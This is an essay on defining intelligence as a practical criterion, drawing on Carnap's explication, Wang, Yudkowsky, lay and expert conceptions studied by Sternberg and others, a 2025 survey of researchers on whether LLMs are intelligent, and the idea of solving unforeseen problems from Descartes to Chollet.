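# What "intelligence" means when it is used as a practical criterion

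## Defining a word and using it to tell things apart

Intelligence, in the ordinary sense of the word, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. People consider some people more intelligent than others and some animals fairly intelligent, and they have argued since the first electronic computers over whether machines can be intelligent. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have no generally accepted definition, but that rarely stops anyone from using the word. Hardly anybody hesitates to call a good engineer intelligent, or to deny that a puddle is. In such cases people rely on a practical criterion, a rough test that is good enough to sort the cases at hand without defining what intelligence ultimately is.

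Specialists can also disagree about what human intelligence is and how far it extends while taking for granted that humans have it. In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said humans are wrong to think of themselves as general, because their intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", the news site The Decoder reported.

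### Four ways of giving a word a meaning

Someone who asks what "intelligent" means may want any of several things, and an answer that satisfies one questioner can be useless to another.

A formal definition is an exact statement, often mathematical, of whether or how far a word applies in every case. For example, a whole number is even if dividing it by two leaves no remainder. By this definition, zero is even just as four is, although people sometimes hesitate over zero.

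A working definition is looser and more temporary. It gives a familiar word a stated meaning for one inquiry, and the inquirers may revise it. For example, a town council counting its cyclists has to decide whether to include someone who rides to the shop twice a year. It might define a cyclist as "anyone who rides at least once a week" and change the definition next year.

An operational definition uses a measuring procedure to fix a word's meaning. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015), the philosopher Georg Brun mentions the hardness of minerals, which mineralogists since Friedrich Mohs have explained in terms of scratching. The harder of two minerals is the one that scratches the other.

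A shopper who presses an avocado and buys it if it gives a little is using a practical criterion for ripeness, and may have no idea what ripening is.

The mineralogist and the shopper both run a test, but only the shopper can find that the result was misleading. If the soft avocado turns out to be bruised and brown inside, the shopper concludes that softness was a bad guide to this one. A mineralogist who uses "harder" to mean only "scratches the other" cannot conclude that the scratch was a bad guide to hardness, because the scratch is all the word means. Psychologists who treat an IQ score as a sign of intelligence differ in the same way from those who define intelligence as whatever IQ tests test. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Joseph Chen, 2026) lists the latter definition among the serious candidates.

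Writers on AI use these labels rather loosely. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, sets out to find an "operational" definition of intelligence but ends with a "working" one that names no measuring procedure. The essay is more useful for its defence of imprecision. Several AI researchers had refused to say when human-level AI would arrive. Pat Hayes, a past president of the field's main American association, called the question unanswerable because he did not consider human-level intelligence a meaningful notion.

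MIRI replied with the history of the self-driving car. A modified 1955 Studebaker could brake for obstacles on its own but needed every turn programmed in advance. In 1995 the Navlab car crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2 percent of the trip. By 2013 Google's cars had covered more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but they still struggled with snow-covered roads. Engineers made this progress without first agreeing on which of these counted as a self-driving car.

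The example supports a little less than it seems to. MIRI concedes in a note that the engineers had precise measures of accident rates, speed and the share of time a car could run unassisted. They could leave the word vague because they had exact numbers for what they were trying to improve.

### Carnap on sharpening a concept

Sometimes a word is too vague for its purpose, and someone has to replace it. The classic account of how to do this comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who needed a clear concept of probability and found the existing ones confused. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he called the procedure explication. It replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum.

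Brun divides the work into two steps. The first is to clarify which use of the old word is at issue, mostly by listing cases where it plainly applies and cases where it plainly does not. An exact definition is not possible at this stage because the old concept is not exact. The second step is to give explicit rules for the new concept, in the vocabulary of the theory that will use it.

Carnap asked four things of the result:

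- Similarity: one can use the new concept in most cases where people used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are explicit enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps in formulating many general statements, such as empirical laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Chen illustrates similarity with a definition that lacks it. Defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres would be simple and exact, but it would measure running speed instead of intelligence.

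Carnap's example was "fish". In everyday use, the word covered whales along with most of what swims in the sea. Zoologists replaced this concept with one that Carnap labelled *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. The new concept is less similar to the old one than it could have been, but it lets zoologists state many general truths that would be false if it included whales. Brun remarks that the everyday concept still suits fishmongers perfectly well.

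Two features of explication matter for a word like "intelligence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, explains that a concept needs explication only if it is too inexact for the purpose at hand. It adds that no explicatum, or replacement concept, is the correct one. Several can coexist for different purposes, and one can only ask which serves better.

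The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a puzzling concept with a precise one changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a clearer vocabulary may leave nothing to solve. For intelligence, it is hard to say that either of them is right in general. A person who asks whether a chess program is "really" intelligent may care about something that no measure of chess strength captures, such as whether the program understands anything. But the person may also have no definite question in mind, in which case Carnap is right to replace the vague word with a precise one.

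### Wang's requirements for "intelligence"

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang applies Carnap's four requirements to intelligence one at a time. Wang first distinguishes dictionary definitions, which describe how people already use a word, from working definitions, which set what a word will mean for a particular project. Wang finds a dictionary definition of "artificial intelligence" easy to give: AI is what AI researchers have been doing. A journal editor can use that definition to decide which submissions belong in the journal. But someone who wants to build an intelligent machine needs a working definition, because AI researchers have been doing many incompatible things.

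Wang's similarity requirement is that such a definition stay close to the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", so it can be neither too narrow nor too broad. It has to apply to a normal human being, but it cannot depend on features that only humans have, because it must leave room for animals, machines and extraterrestrials. A definition that everything satisfies would be worthless, and Wang observes that most people do not call an ordinary program for sorting or arithmetic intelligent, even though it is useful.

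An exact definition of intelligence should not rely on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless those words are defined first, and defining them is no easier. Wang does not expect a wholly formal definition to succeed, because intelligence is something in the world and people would still have to interpret the formula whenever they applied it. A builder can use a fruitful definition to decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. The definition should also be simple, because simple concepts are easier to use.

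These demands conflict. In the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang points out that a simpler and more exact definition is often further from the word's everyday meaning, while the everyday meaning itself is too uncertain to build a theory on. Every definition is therefore a compromise, and researchers weigh the demands differently. Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

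Of the alternatives Wang considers, Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems" is the closest to everyday usage. On this view, a computer resembles a human mind if it gives similar solutions to similar problems, however it reaches them. Wang grants that people judge one another this way, but it is hard to say which problems require intelligence. If all of them do, AI is another name for automation. If only problems that no machine can solve require it, a problem stops counting once a machine solves it, and AI is always whatever nobody has done yet. Wang adds that people are reluctant to call a solution intelligent, even a perfect one, if a program found it by trying every possibility. Any criterion based on problem-solving has to address both objections.

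### Pointing at fire

Carnap and Wang discuss what makes a definition good. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) is more interested in when to offer one. The paper is about I. J. Good's 1965 conjecture that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky uses a story about fire to explain what "intelligence" means in the paper.

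Suppose an early scientist asks why fire is hot, and someone demands to know exactly what "fire" means. The best reply is to point at the bright, hot, orangey-red stuff coming out of a heap of sticks. Everyone present then knows what the question is about, and they can still disagree about the explanation. Defining fire as the release of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things, would be a mistake even for a scientist who believes in phlogiston. That definition is a theory of fire, so it belongs in the answer. Including it in the question makes the question depend on the theory, which is wrong because phlogiston does not exist.

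Yudkowsky treats intelligence the same way. To ask the question, he points to the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, price bonds, invent guns and work out gravity from lights moving in the sky. He also has a definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", but presents it as part of his own theory, which others may reject while still discussing the same thing.

The paper also shows how a definition adopted too early can mislead. One can define a machine's "self-improvement" as an increase in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated system, meaning the length of the shortest program that would produce it. One can then prove that self-improvement grows only as the logarithm of time, which is very slow. Yudkowsky does not dispute the proof, but it applies to the machines people were worried about only if a machine must become more complex in this sense, while isolated,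 before it can do anything impressive. He thinks that is plainly false.

Yudkowsky writes that if something is powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures its energy, it hardly matters whether we call it intelligent. In a footnote, he describes a debate with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of AI. In Yudkowsky's account, Lanier argued that calling computers intelligent encourages people to act more mechanically, and that AI was therefore impossible. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether a program that wrote other programs, built its own nanotechnology, flew to Alpha Centauri and started building a Dyson sphere would not be intelligent.

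This works as a reply to the claim that AI is impossible, because a word's bad effect on the people who use it is not evidence about what machines can do. But it doesn't address the rest of Lanier's complaint, since calling machines intelligent might well be bad for people even if the machines reach Alpha Centauri.

Defining a word by pointing at examples has its own weakness: it picks out the clear cases but leaves the borderline ones open. Someone who knew fire only from examples could not have told whether the setting sun, which is bright, hot and orangey-red, was a fire. It isn't, because nothing in the sun burns, but people needed a theory to find that out. Pointing at brains to define intelligence leaves borderline cases open in the same way.

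### The trouble with a vague word

A more practical objection to doing without a definition is that people who share a vague word can talk past each other for a long time. In January 2026 the heads of two AI companies gave very different accounts of how close human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) was. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the world was already beginning to slip past it, while Hassabis gave even odds that AGI might arrive within the decade and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. They may have disagreed about what the machines could do, or they may only have meant different things by "AGI", and a listener can't tell which from the two statements alone.

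Carnap found the same problem with probability. Chen recounts that scholars had been criticising each other's definitions, and Carnap concluded that they had two different concepts in mind: how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. A vague word can also make people seem to agree when they do not. Yudkowsky's essay *Taboo Your Words* (2008) imagines a group of futurists who mostly say yes when asked whether there will be artificial intelligence in thirty years, and who congratulate themselves on their consensus. If they had to say what they expect to see without using the term, they might well disagree.

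In the party game Taboo, players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it. Yudkowsky recommends avoiding disputed words in arguments too. In one example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. If neither can use the word "sound", Albert says that there are vibrations in the air, Barry says that nobody has an auditory experience, and they find that they agree. In other cases the exercise reveals a real disagreement. If Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to live, they will still disagree whatever words they use. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* applies the exercise to intelligence and suggests that people talk instead about problem-solving ability, or whatever else they had in mind.

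Some forecasts from January 2026 were already in roughly this form. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted at Davos that AI would be doing all the work of software developers within twelve months. One can check that without settling what intelligence is. His other forecast, "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, still needs a definition of "Nobel-level" that one can check.

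*Taboo Your Words* warns against inventing a new term to replace a disputed one. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes one such proposal, by LeCun and several co-authors. Their term may be better than AGI, but people can misunderstand each other just as easily with it unless they say which abilities they mean. Describing those abilities takes more effort than using a single word, as Yudkowsky admits, and the descriptions are somewhat vague too. People can stop clarifying once they know what each of them expects to observe, usually well before anyone has a formal definition.

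### A criterion for intelligence

When people call an engineer intelligent but not a puddle, they seem to have in mind an ability that can be described without using the word. For practical purposes, it is reasonable to call a thing intelligent if it solves many kinds of problems, including unforeseen ones, by a process that steers toward solutions.

"Many kinds" requires generality, the range of different kinds of problems a system can solve or learn to solve. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, lacked generality, and Yudkowsky names that as what separates it from humans. An unforeseen problem is one for which neither the solver's experience nor its makers supplied a ready solution, so a machine that only looks up stored answers does not meet the definition, however many it stores. The last clause excludes undirected processes, such as rainwater running down a hillside,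 which produce results without representing or aiming at them.

This criterion partly addresses Wang's complaints about "the ability to solve hard problems". Under it, no particular problem requires intelligence, so there is no list of such problems for machines to shorten by solving them. An arithmetic program fails because its range is too narrow, and most people would agree that it isn't intelligent. Exhaustive search is harder to classify, because a program that tries every possibility and keeps the one that works is, in a sense, steering toward a solution.

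By Carnap's standards, the criterion is simple and close to ordinary use, but it is not exact. It does not specify how many kinds count as "many" or how new a problem has to be, so ranking two capable systems will require a more exact criterion. It also does not depend on what the solver is made of or whether it has experiences. MIRI defends the same omission in its own definition, arguing that performance is usually what people care about and that those who also care about consciousness already have a word for it.

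## What laypeople and researchers mean by intelligence

This criterion rests on an assumption about what people mean when they call an engineer intelligent. Psychologists can check it by asking people. In *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (1985), the psychologist Robert Sternberg used the term "implicit theories" for the ideas that such questions uncover. People already hold these theories, so researchers have to discover them, whereas psychologists construct explicit theories from people's performance on tests.

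### What laypeople list

Sternberg and three colleagues published the best-known study of lay conceptions in 1981. Sternberg's 1980 report *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* describes its three experiments. In the first, the researchers asked people at a college library, a supermarket and a railway station to list behaviours typical of "intelligence", "academic intelligence", "everyday intelligence" or "unintelligence". In the second, experts on intelligence and laypeople who were not students rated the listed behaviours, including how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person. In the third, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and rated their intelligence.

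The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. The laypeople's ratings fell into three groups:

- Practical problem-solving ability: reasons logically and well, identifies connections among ideas, sees all aspects of a problem.
- Verbal ability: speaks clearly and articulately, converses well.
- Social competence: accepts others for what they are, admits mistakes, displays interest in the world at large.

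The experts' ratings produced similar factors, and Sternberg called the agreement between the two groups surprising. People also seemed to use these ideals to judge themselves and others. Laypeople whose self-descriptions came closer to the ideal tended to score higher on an IQ test.

Descriptions of an ideally intelligent person include problem-solving, as the criterion requires, but also conversation and good manners. This is probably due in part to the question, since people asked to describe such a person may well describe an ideal acquaintance, and they like acquaintances who admit mistakes. Hardly anyone would use that trait to distinguish an engineer from something with no intelligence at all.

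None of the three factors is specifically about new problems, but Cynthia Berg and Sternberg found one that is in a 1992 study of how people picture intelligence at different ages. The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt describes the study in a review titled *Conceptions of Intelligence*. Berg and Sternberg asked 152 people aged 17 to 83 to list intelligent behaviours and got 214. After they removed the duplicates, another 140 people rated how well each behaviour applied to someone aged 30, 50 or 70. The ratings for 30-year-olds and 50-year-olds correlated at 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.59 between the ratings for 50 and 70, and only 0.16 between those for 30 and 70.

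The behaviours again formed three groups: everyday competence, verbal competence, and what Berg's later chapter *Intellectual Development in Adulthood* calls "interest in, and ability to deal with, novelty". Raters of all ages thought the third was most typical of the young. Rabbitt observes that this ability is not part of any particular skill or body of knowledge. A person needs it to become competent in any of several fields. This is very close to the criterion, which requires solving many kinds of problems, including unforeseen ones.

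Rabbitt also objects that Berg and Sternberg asked only for examples of intelligent behaviour, so they were almost bound to conclude that people think of intelligence in terms of examples. Someone who believed that intelligence was a matter of fast nerves had no way to say so.

When the question is more open, people most often mention knowledge instead. In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) asked 402 Americans, nearly all aged 18 to 30, what "being intelligent" meant to them. Two of the researchers coded the ideas in each reply. Knowledge came up in 49 percent of the replies, several kinds or components of intelligence in about 30 percent, deep understanding or mastery in 29 percent, and creativity in only 6 percent. Many respondents also mentioned applying knowledge or using it to solve problems, and Coane and colleagues sum up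 the lay view as "Knowledge Plus".

This result counts somewhat against the criterion, which does not include knowledge. But people don't call an encyclopedia intelligent, however much it contains. They may mention knowledge because it is a good sign of intelligence in other people, who had to learn what they know. It is a weaker sign in a machine that someone else has filled with facts.

Two other studies used real people as examples of intelligence. In *Does gender make any difference?*, a Finnish study, 152 adults described an adult they knew and considered intelligent. They mentioned many qualities but treated problem-solving as the essence of intelligence. In *Intelligence*, a summary of its work, the Paulhus Lab reports that it asked students to name intelligent people. The nominations stayed fairly stable over 20 years and fell into five types: scientific, artistic, entrepreneurial,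 moral and communicator. People who agree on who is intelligent may therefore still have quite different qualities in mind.

### How much laypeople agree

In Sternberg's 1985 paper, thirty adults from New Haven rated 156 behaviours from 1 to 9 for how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person. To check how consistent the ratings were, Sternberg compared one half of the raters with the other. He reported a reliability of 0.93 out of a possible 1, which looks like strong evidence of a shared concept of intelligence.

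That number describes the group's average, and averages hide a lot of individual disagreement. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the standard formula (due to Spearman and Brown) gives the average of n people a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). For thirty people, an r of just 0.3 is enough:

30 × 0.3 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) = 9 / 9.7 ≈ 0.93

So Sternberg's result is compatible with any two New Haven residents agreeing only modestly about which behaviours are the most intelligent. The average from thirty more residents would be much the same, even though any one resident's answer is hard to predict.

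### What people use the word for

Lists of behaviours don't explain why people call each other intelligent. In *Street Smarts*, the philosopher Devin Curry (2021) addresses this question by examining "folk psychological intelligence", meaning whatever laypeople attribute to someone when they call that person smart. Curry finds that people use these attributions in four ways. They use them to predict who will succeed and to explain why someone has succeeded. They also use them to evaluate one another, as voters do with presidential candidates, and to regulate behaviour, as when parents push a promising child towards whatever the community values.

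On Curry's account, a person is intelligent in this everyday sense if they are comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the speaker considers worth solving. Curry follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who thought of intelligence as a disposition, or standing tendency, to think and act correctly. Working-memory research may one day explain this tendency, but someone who calls a neighbour clever is not making a claim about working memory or any other mechanism in the brain.

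Curry's main example comes from Usenge, a village in Kenya where more than 95 percent of the children have illnesses caused by parasites. The children treat themselves and others with herbal medicines. Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested the children's knowledge of these remedies and also gave them conventional tests. Knowledge of the remedies did not correlate with abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with scores on a vocabulary test in English, the school's language. Many families see little use in formal schooling, and some people refuse to take studious children as apprentices. Curry concludes that smart children in Usenge can be expected to skip school.

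An American teacher might therefore consider a child unintelligent while the child's uncle considers the same child bright. In Curry's view neither is mistaken, because the child is unintelligent by the teacher's standard and intelligent by the uncle's. Curry does not think anyone can make a child intelligent by saying so, because the child's ability to treat an illness is real regardless of who judges it. The speaker's standard only determines whether that ability counts as intelligence.

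If the uncle and the teacher played Yudkowsky's game of Taboo and could not use the word "intelligent", they would probably agree that the child knows a lot about herbs and not much English. They would still disagree about which of the two a child should learn, but that disagreement is about how to live in Usenge.

Curry's account partly supports the practical criterion. Many people, and perhaps all, count getting familiar problems right and learning quickly to solve new ones as part of intelligence. Curry warns, though, that everyone's idea of intelligence also includes other things. For the uncle, knowing the right herbs is part of being intelligent, so an account that omits this knowledge misses part of what he means.

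The attributions that Curry studies also differ from the criterion in purpose. They compare people with each other, whereas the criterion sorts things into intelligent and unintelligent. A student who calls a classmate stupid does not mean that the classmate lacks intelligence in the way a puddle does. Nearly all the lay studies are about comparing people. Sternberg's shoppers described intelligent and unintelligent behaviour in human beings, so their lists are only indirect evidence of what they would have said about a dog or a chess program.

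### Social and moral qualities

Curry cites research that found some notion of intelligence in every culture studied, but these notions vary a good deal. The Chewa of Zambia consider obedience and cooperation central to intelligence. The Luo of Kenya have four terms for intelligence, based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative. In the United States, white and Asian parents who stress success at school tend to associate intelligence with analytical ability, while Latino parents who stress success with other people tend to associate it with social competence.

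Chinese traditions treat morality as a large part of intelligence. *Human abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) describes a Confucian ideal in which the intelligent person is benevolent, does what is right and studies with enthusiasm throughout life. The Taoist ideal involves humility, independence from conventional standards and full knowledge of oneself and one's circumstances.

Shih-ying Yang and Sternberg looked for traces of these ideals in contemporary Taiwan. *On Human Intelligence*, an online copy of the same review, lists the five factors they found: a general cognitive factor, interpersonal intelligence, intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself), intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. The last two concern when to display one's intelligence and when to hide it. However, a 1994 study of Chinese conceptions found three factors (nonverbal reasoning,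 verbal reasoning and rote memory), none of them social or moral. According to the review, the two studies may have differed in population, method or timing.

Conceptions of intelligence overlap across cultures and do not divide neatly into problem-solving for Americans and virtue for everyone else. Social competence was one of the three factors in Sternberg's American study. Coane and colleagues cite a Korean study in which people who rated fictitious characters gave less weight to social competence than Americans did. They also cite a review in which Asian, African and Western conceptions all included cognitive abilities, knowledge and social skills, with different emphases.

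Translation also affects the findings, because a researcher in Kenya has to decide which Luo words count as words for intelligence. Someone who counted all four candidate terms would report a striking cultural difference, but someone who counted only the knowledge-based term would report that the same speakers think about intelligence much as American schoolteachers do.

The safest conclusion is that people almost everywhere include problem solving in what they mean by intelligence, and that many include more. The criterion leaves out benevolence and humility. This does little harm when judging whether a machine or an octopus is intelligent, but it would do more if someone used the criterion to tell a Chewa parent which of two children was more intelligent.

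### Experts from 1921 to 2007

In 1921 the editors of the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked specialists what intelligence is and received 14 answers. Sternberg quotes two of them. Lewis Terman defined it as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and Rudolf Pintner as the "ability to adapt oneself adequately to relatively new situations in life". An animal that copes well with a new habitat but cannot think abstractly is intelligent by Pintner's definition and not by Terman's.

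Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the 1921 exercise with about two dozen experts in 1986 and published the essays as *What Is Intelligence?* The answers varied at least as much as they had the first time. Some contributors placed intelligence inside the individual, and some placed it in the interaction between the individual and the environment. Others placed it in the environment, whose demands determine what counts as intelligent. Sternberg and Kaufman still see continuity between the two sets of answers. Both emphasised the abilities to learn and to adapt to the environment, and the 1986 experts added metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking.

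The experts of 1921 seem to have differed from today's laypeople on whether intelligence is separate from knowledge. According to Coane and colleagues, the experts generally agreed that intelligence is at least partly innate, and so distinct from knowledge, which people acquire. Almost half of Coane's respondents mentioned knowledge when they explained what being intelligent meant.

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a collection of definitions of intelligence from psychology, dictionaries and AI research. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) counts 72 definitions in the collection and identifies two common ideas, that intelligence belongs to an agent acting in some environment and that it involves adapting to new situations. The second idea is roughly Pintner's. Ability with new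 problems is thus the element that has lasted longest in experts' definitions, and the laypeople in Berg and Sternberg's research associated it with the young.

### A survey of 303 researchers

Højer and colleagues studied what researchers mean by "intelligence" now that so many work on large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they circulated a questionnaire through mailing lists and social media and received 303 complete responses. Most came from academics in Europe and North America, and the fields represented included language technology, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and cognitive science.

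Seventy-two definitions are too many for a questionnaire, so the researchers condensed them and some other literature into ten criteria, each with a short explanation. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of "intelligence", and then the ones they thought current LLM-based systems lacked.

| Criterion | Explanation in the survey, shortened | Relevant | Lacking in LLM-based systems |
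|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | logical inference | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | learning or gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | anticipating events and organising actions | 70% | 58% |
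| Perception | extracting useful information and acting on it | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | accomplishing defined objectives | 55% | 32% |
| Environment interaction | being embedded in a physical or virtual environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | being situated in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

Respondents selected generalization, adaptability and reasoning most often, and those who selected generalization were especially likely to select adaptability too. Both involve coping with what is new. More respondents selected these than "problem solving", which the survey restricted to familiar domains, so the results fit the criterion's emphasis on unforeseen problems well. The results offer less support for its requirement that a process steer toward solutions. The nearest item is goal achievement, which only 55 percent selected. The survey's full explanation of that item also mentioned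 optimising for specific tasks, so people who associate intelligence with breadth may have been less inclined to select it.

About 29 percent of respondents agreed that the systems of the time were intelligent, and 71 percent disagreed. 40 percent expected future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent. Only 16.2 percent named creating intelligent technology among their research goals, compared with 72.5 percent for adding to scientific knowledge and 58.1 percent for creating something practically useful. Those who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely to think that existing systems were intelligent. It is unclear from the survey whether having this goal encourages the belief or whether people who already hold the belief are drawn to the work.

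The respondents were also interested in the topic, so they may not be typical. Another 86 people did not finish the questionnaire, and many of them stopped just after the background questions. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers who volunteer for a survey on intelligence find it hard to specify what they mean by the term. Some answers are also odd. Although ChatGPT has no body, 47 percent did not tick embodiment as something LLM-based systems lacked.

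The 29 percent figure dates from the winter of 2024–25, and much stronger systems have since replaced the ones respondents were judging. Such opinions can change quickly. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In Højer's later survey, only about a third of respondents listed understanding as something the systems lacked. The two questions differed, so the comparison is rough.

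### Why shared criteria leave cases open

A survey of usage can clarify how people use an existing word, which is the first step of Carnap's explication, but it cannot show that ordinary use is the best guide to the thing the word names. For example, a poll of sailors before modern zoology would have correctly found that they called whales fish, even though whales are mammals.

People who agree on the criteria for intelligence can still disagree about what meets them. Højer and colleagues found almost no differences between the criteria that junior and senior researchers chose. But about 56 percent of students and 48 percent of postdocs called current AI systems intelligent, compared with roughly 23 percent of senior researchers.

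Some respondents must have disagreed about the facts, since only slightly more than half said that the systems lacked generalization. Others may have required different amounts of it, because the questionnaire let them tick "generalization" but not say how much they required. Several complained that intelligence is a matter of degree.

In the published results, 71 percent of respondents denied that the systems were intelligent, while 54 percent said that the systems lacked generalization, the most popular criterion. At least 17 percent therefore denied that the systems were intelligent without marking generalization as missing. Those people may have found the systems lacking in some other respect, such as reasoning, or had a requirement that was not on the list. In the optional comments, several respondents mentioned being alive, conscious or self-aware.

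Højer and colleagues also gave respondents a list of living things and machines and asked which ones they would consider intelligent. Nearly everyone chose humans. Every living thing on the list except the amoeba ranked above every machine, and LLM-based systems ranked between ants and amoebas. Generalization, adaptability and reasoning alone don't easily explain this ranking, because few people credit ants with much logical inference. Respondents may have been thinking of how ants cope with a changing environment, or giving living things the benefit of the doubt.

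Two researchers who both select "generalization" as a criterion for intelligence may still disagree about whether a system meets it. Suppose a system writes a working program for a task that no one has set before, using techniques that all appear somewhere in its training text. One researcher may say that it has handled a new situation, and the other that it has only recombined existing techniques.

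## Solving problems that were not foreseen

The two researchers disagree about what makes a problem new. This matters because the practical criterion requires an intelligent thing to solve some problems that nobody prepared it for. Solving a problem is much less impressive when the solver already had the answer. A student who has seen the exam beforehand, for example, can get full marks without knowing the subject.

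### From Descartes to LeCun

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes imagined a machine built to look and act like a human being and proposed two ways of telling it from a real person. First, the machine might cry out when someone hurt it, but it could not arrange its words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, it might do many things as well as people do, or better, but it would fail at others, which would show that it did not act from knowledge.

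Descartes gave a mechanical reason for this. In the translation reprinted in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*, he calls reason "an universal instrument", whereas a machine's organs "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". He concluded that it was "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with every situation in life.

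That was reasonable to believe about clockwork, but it is false of computers. The same computer can play chess and run a payroll, and a program that learns can acquire abilities nobody gave it. The test is still useful even though the argument for it fails. If a machine can do only what its builder arranged for, we can find that out by giving it something else to do.

Psychologists came to a similar idea when they began testing schoolchildren. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern, who devised the intelligence quotient, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt one's thinking consciously to new demands, or "general intellectual adaptability to new tasks and conditions of life" (quoted in Heinemann, 2023, *Almost Forgotten Research Contexts*). He called talent a "material" efficiency and intelligence a "formal" one. A reviewer of the English edition, *The Psychological Methods of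 Testing Intelligence*, called this confusing in 1915. Stern seems to have meant that intelligence, unlike talent, isn't limited to a particular subject matter such as music.

S. S. Colvin of Brown University, a contributor to the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, found the emphasis on new problems too narrow. He preferred to define intelligence as the capacity to learn, and saw it as an advantage that this definition includes animals that learn only by trial and error. He also observed that the psychologists' own tests contained few new problems. Vocabulary and arithmetic questions require little ingenuity. They show how well people learn by showing what they have already learned, which works only if everyone who takes the test has had the same opportunity to learn it.

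A year later, Lightner Witmer, the editor of *The Psychological Clinic*, published the simplest version of the idea. His *Intelligence? A Definition* (1922) opens with "Intelligence is the ability to solve a new problem." Witmer counted an old problem as new to any person or group who was stuck on it and did not know how to solve it. A child who works out for herself how to find the area of a triangle has solved a new problem, even though mathematicians have known how for thousands of years.

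Witmer also distinguished specialised intelligence, the ability to solve new problems in one field, from general intelligence, which increases with the number of fields the ability covers. The practical criterion likewise requires the ability to solve problems that are new and of many kinds.

In a 2026 LinkedIn post, LeCun used this idea to suggest that current language models are not intelligent, because intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training, not by accumulated knowledge or skills. He cited a saying attributed to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, which reported the post, calls the saying a paraphrase of Piaget's position, so the wording may not be Piaget's own.

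Taken literally, "without any prior training" is too strict, because a person who had never learned anything could not solve anything either. A more reasonable requirement is that the solver has had no training on the problem itself or on one so similar that the same solution works. Whether language models meet that requirement depends on what they can do and what their makers trained them on, and the saying doesn't help us determine either.

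### Unforeseen by whom?

A problem can be new to a machine even if the people who built it foresaw that kind of problem. When Deep Blue played Kasparov, it met chess positions that had never occurred in any game before. These were new problems in a sense, but Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would meet unfamiliar positions and had given it a method for dealing with them.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes between handling situations that a system has not met itself and handling situations that its developers have not met either, which is a greater achievement. Chollet wants tests of intelligence to take the developers into account, because a system with ordinary abilities can perform very well if its developers know in advance what situations it will face. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes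 general intelligence as efficiently acquiring new skills and solving novel problems for which a system was "neither explicitly designed nor trained".

Animals have no developers, but natural selection can do a similar job. A foal stands up within an hour or two of birth. Although it has never stood before, standing is not an unforeseen problem in the relevant sense, because natural selection acting on its ancestors has supplied most of the solution.

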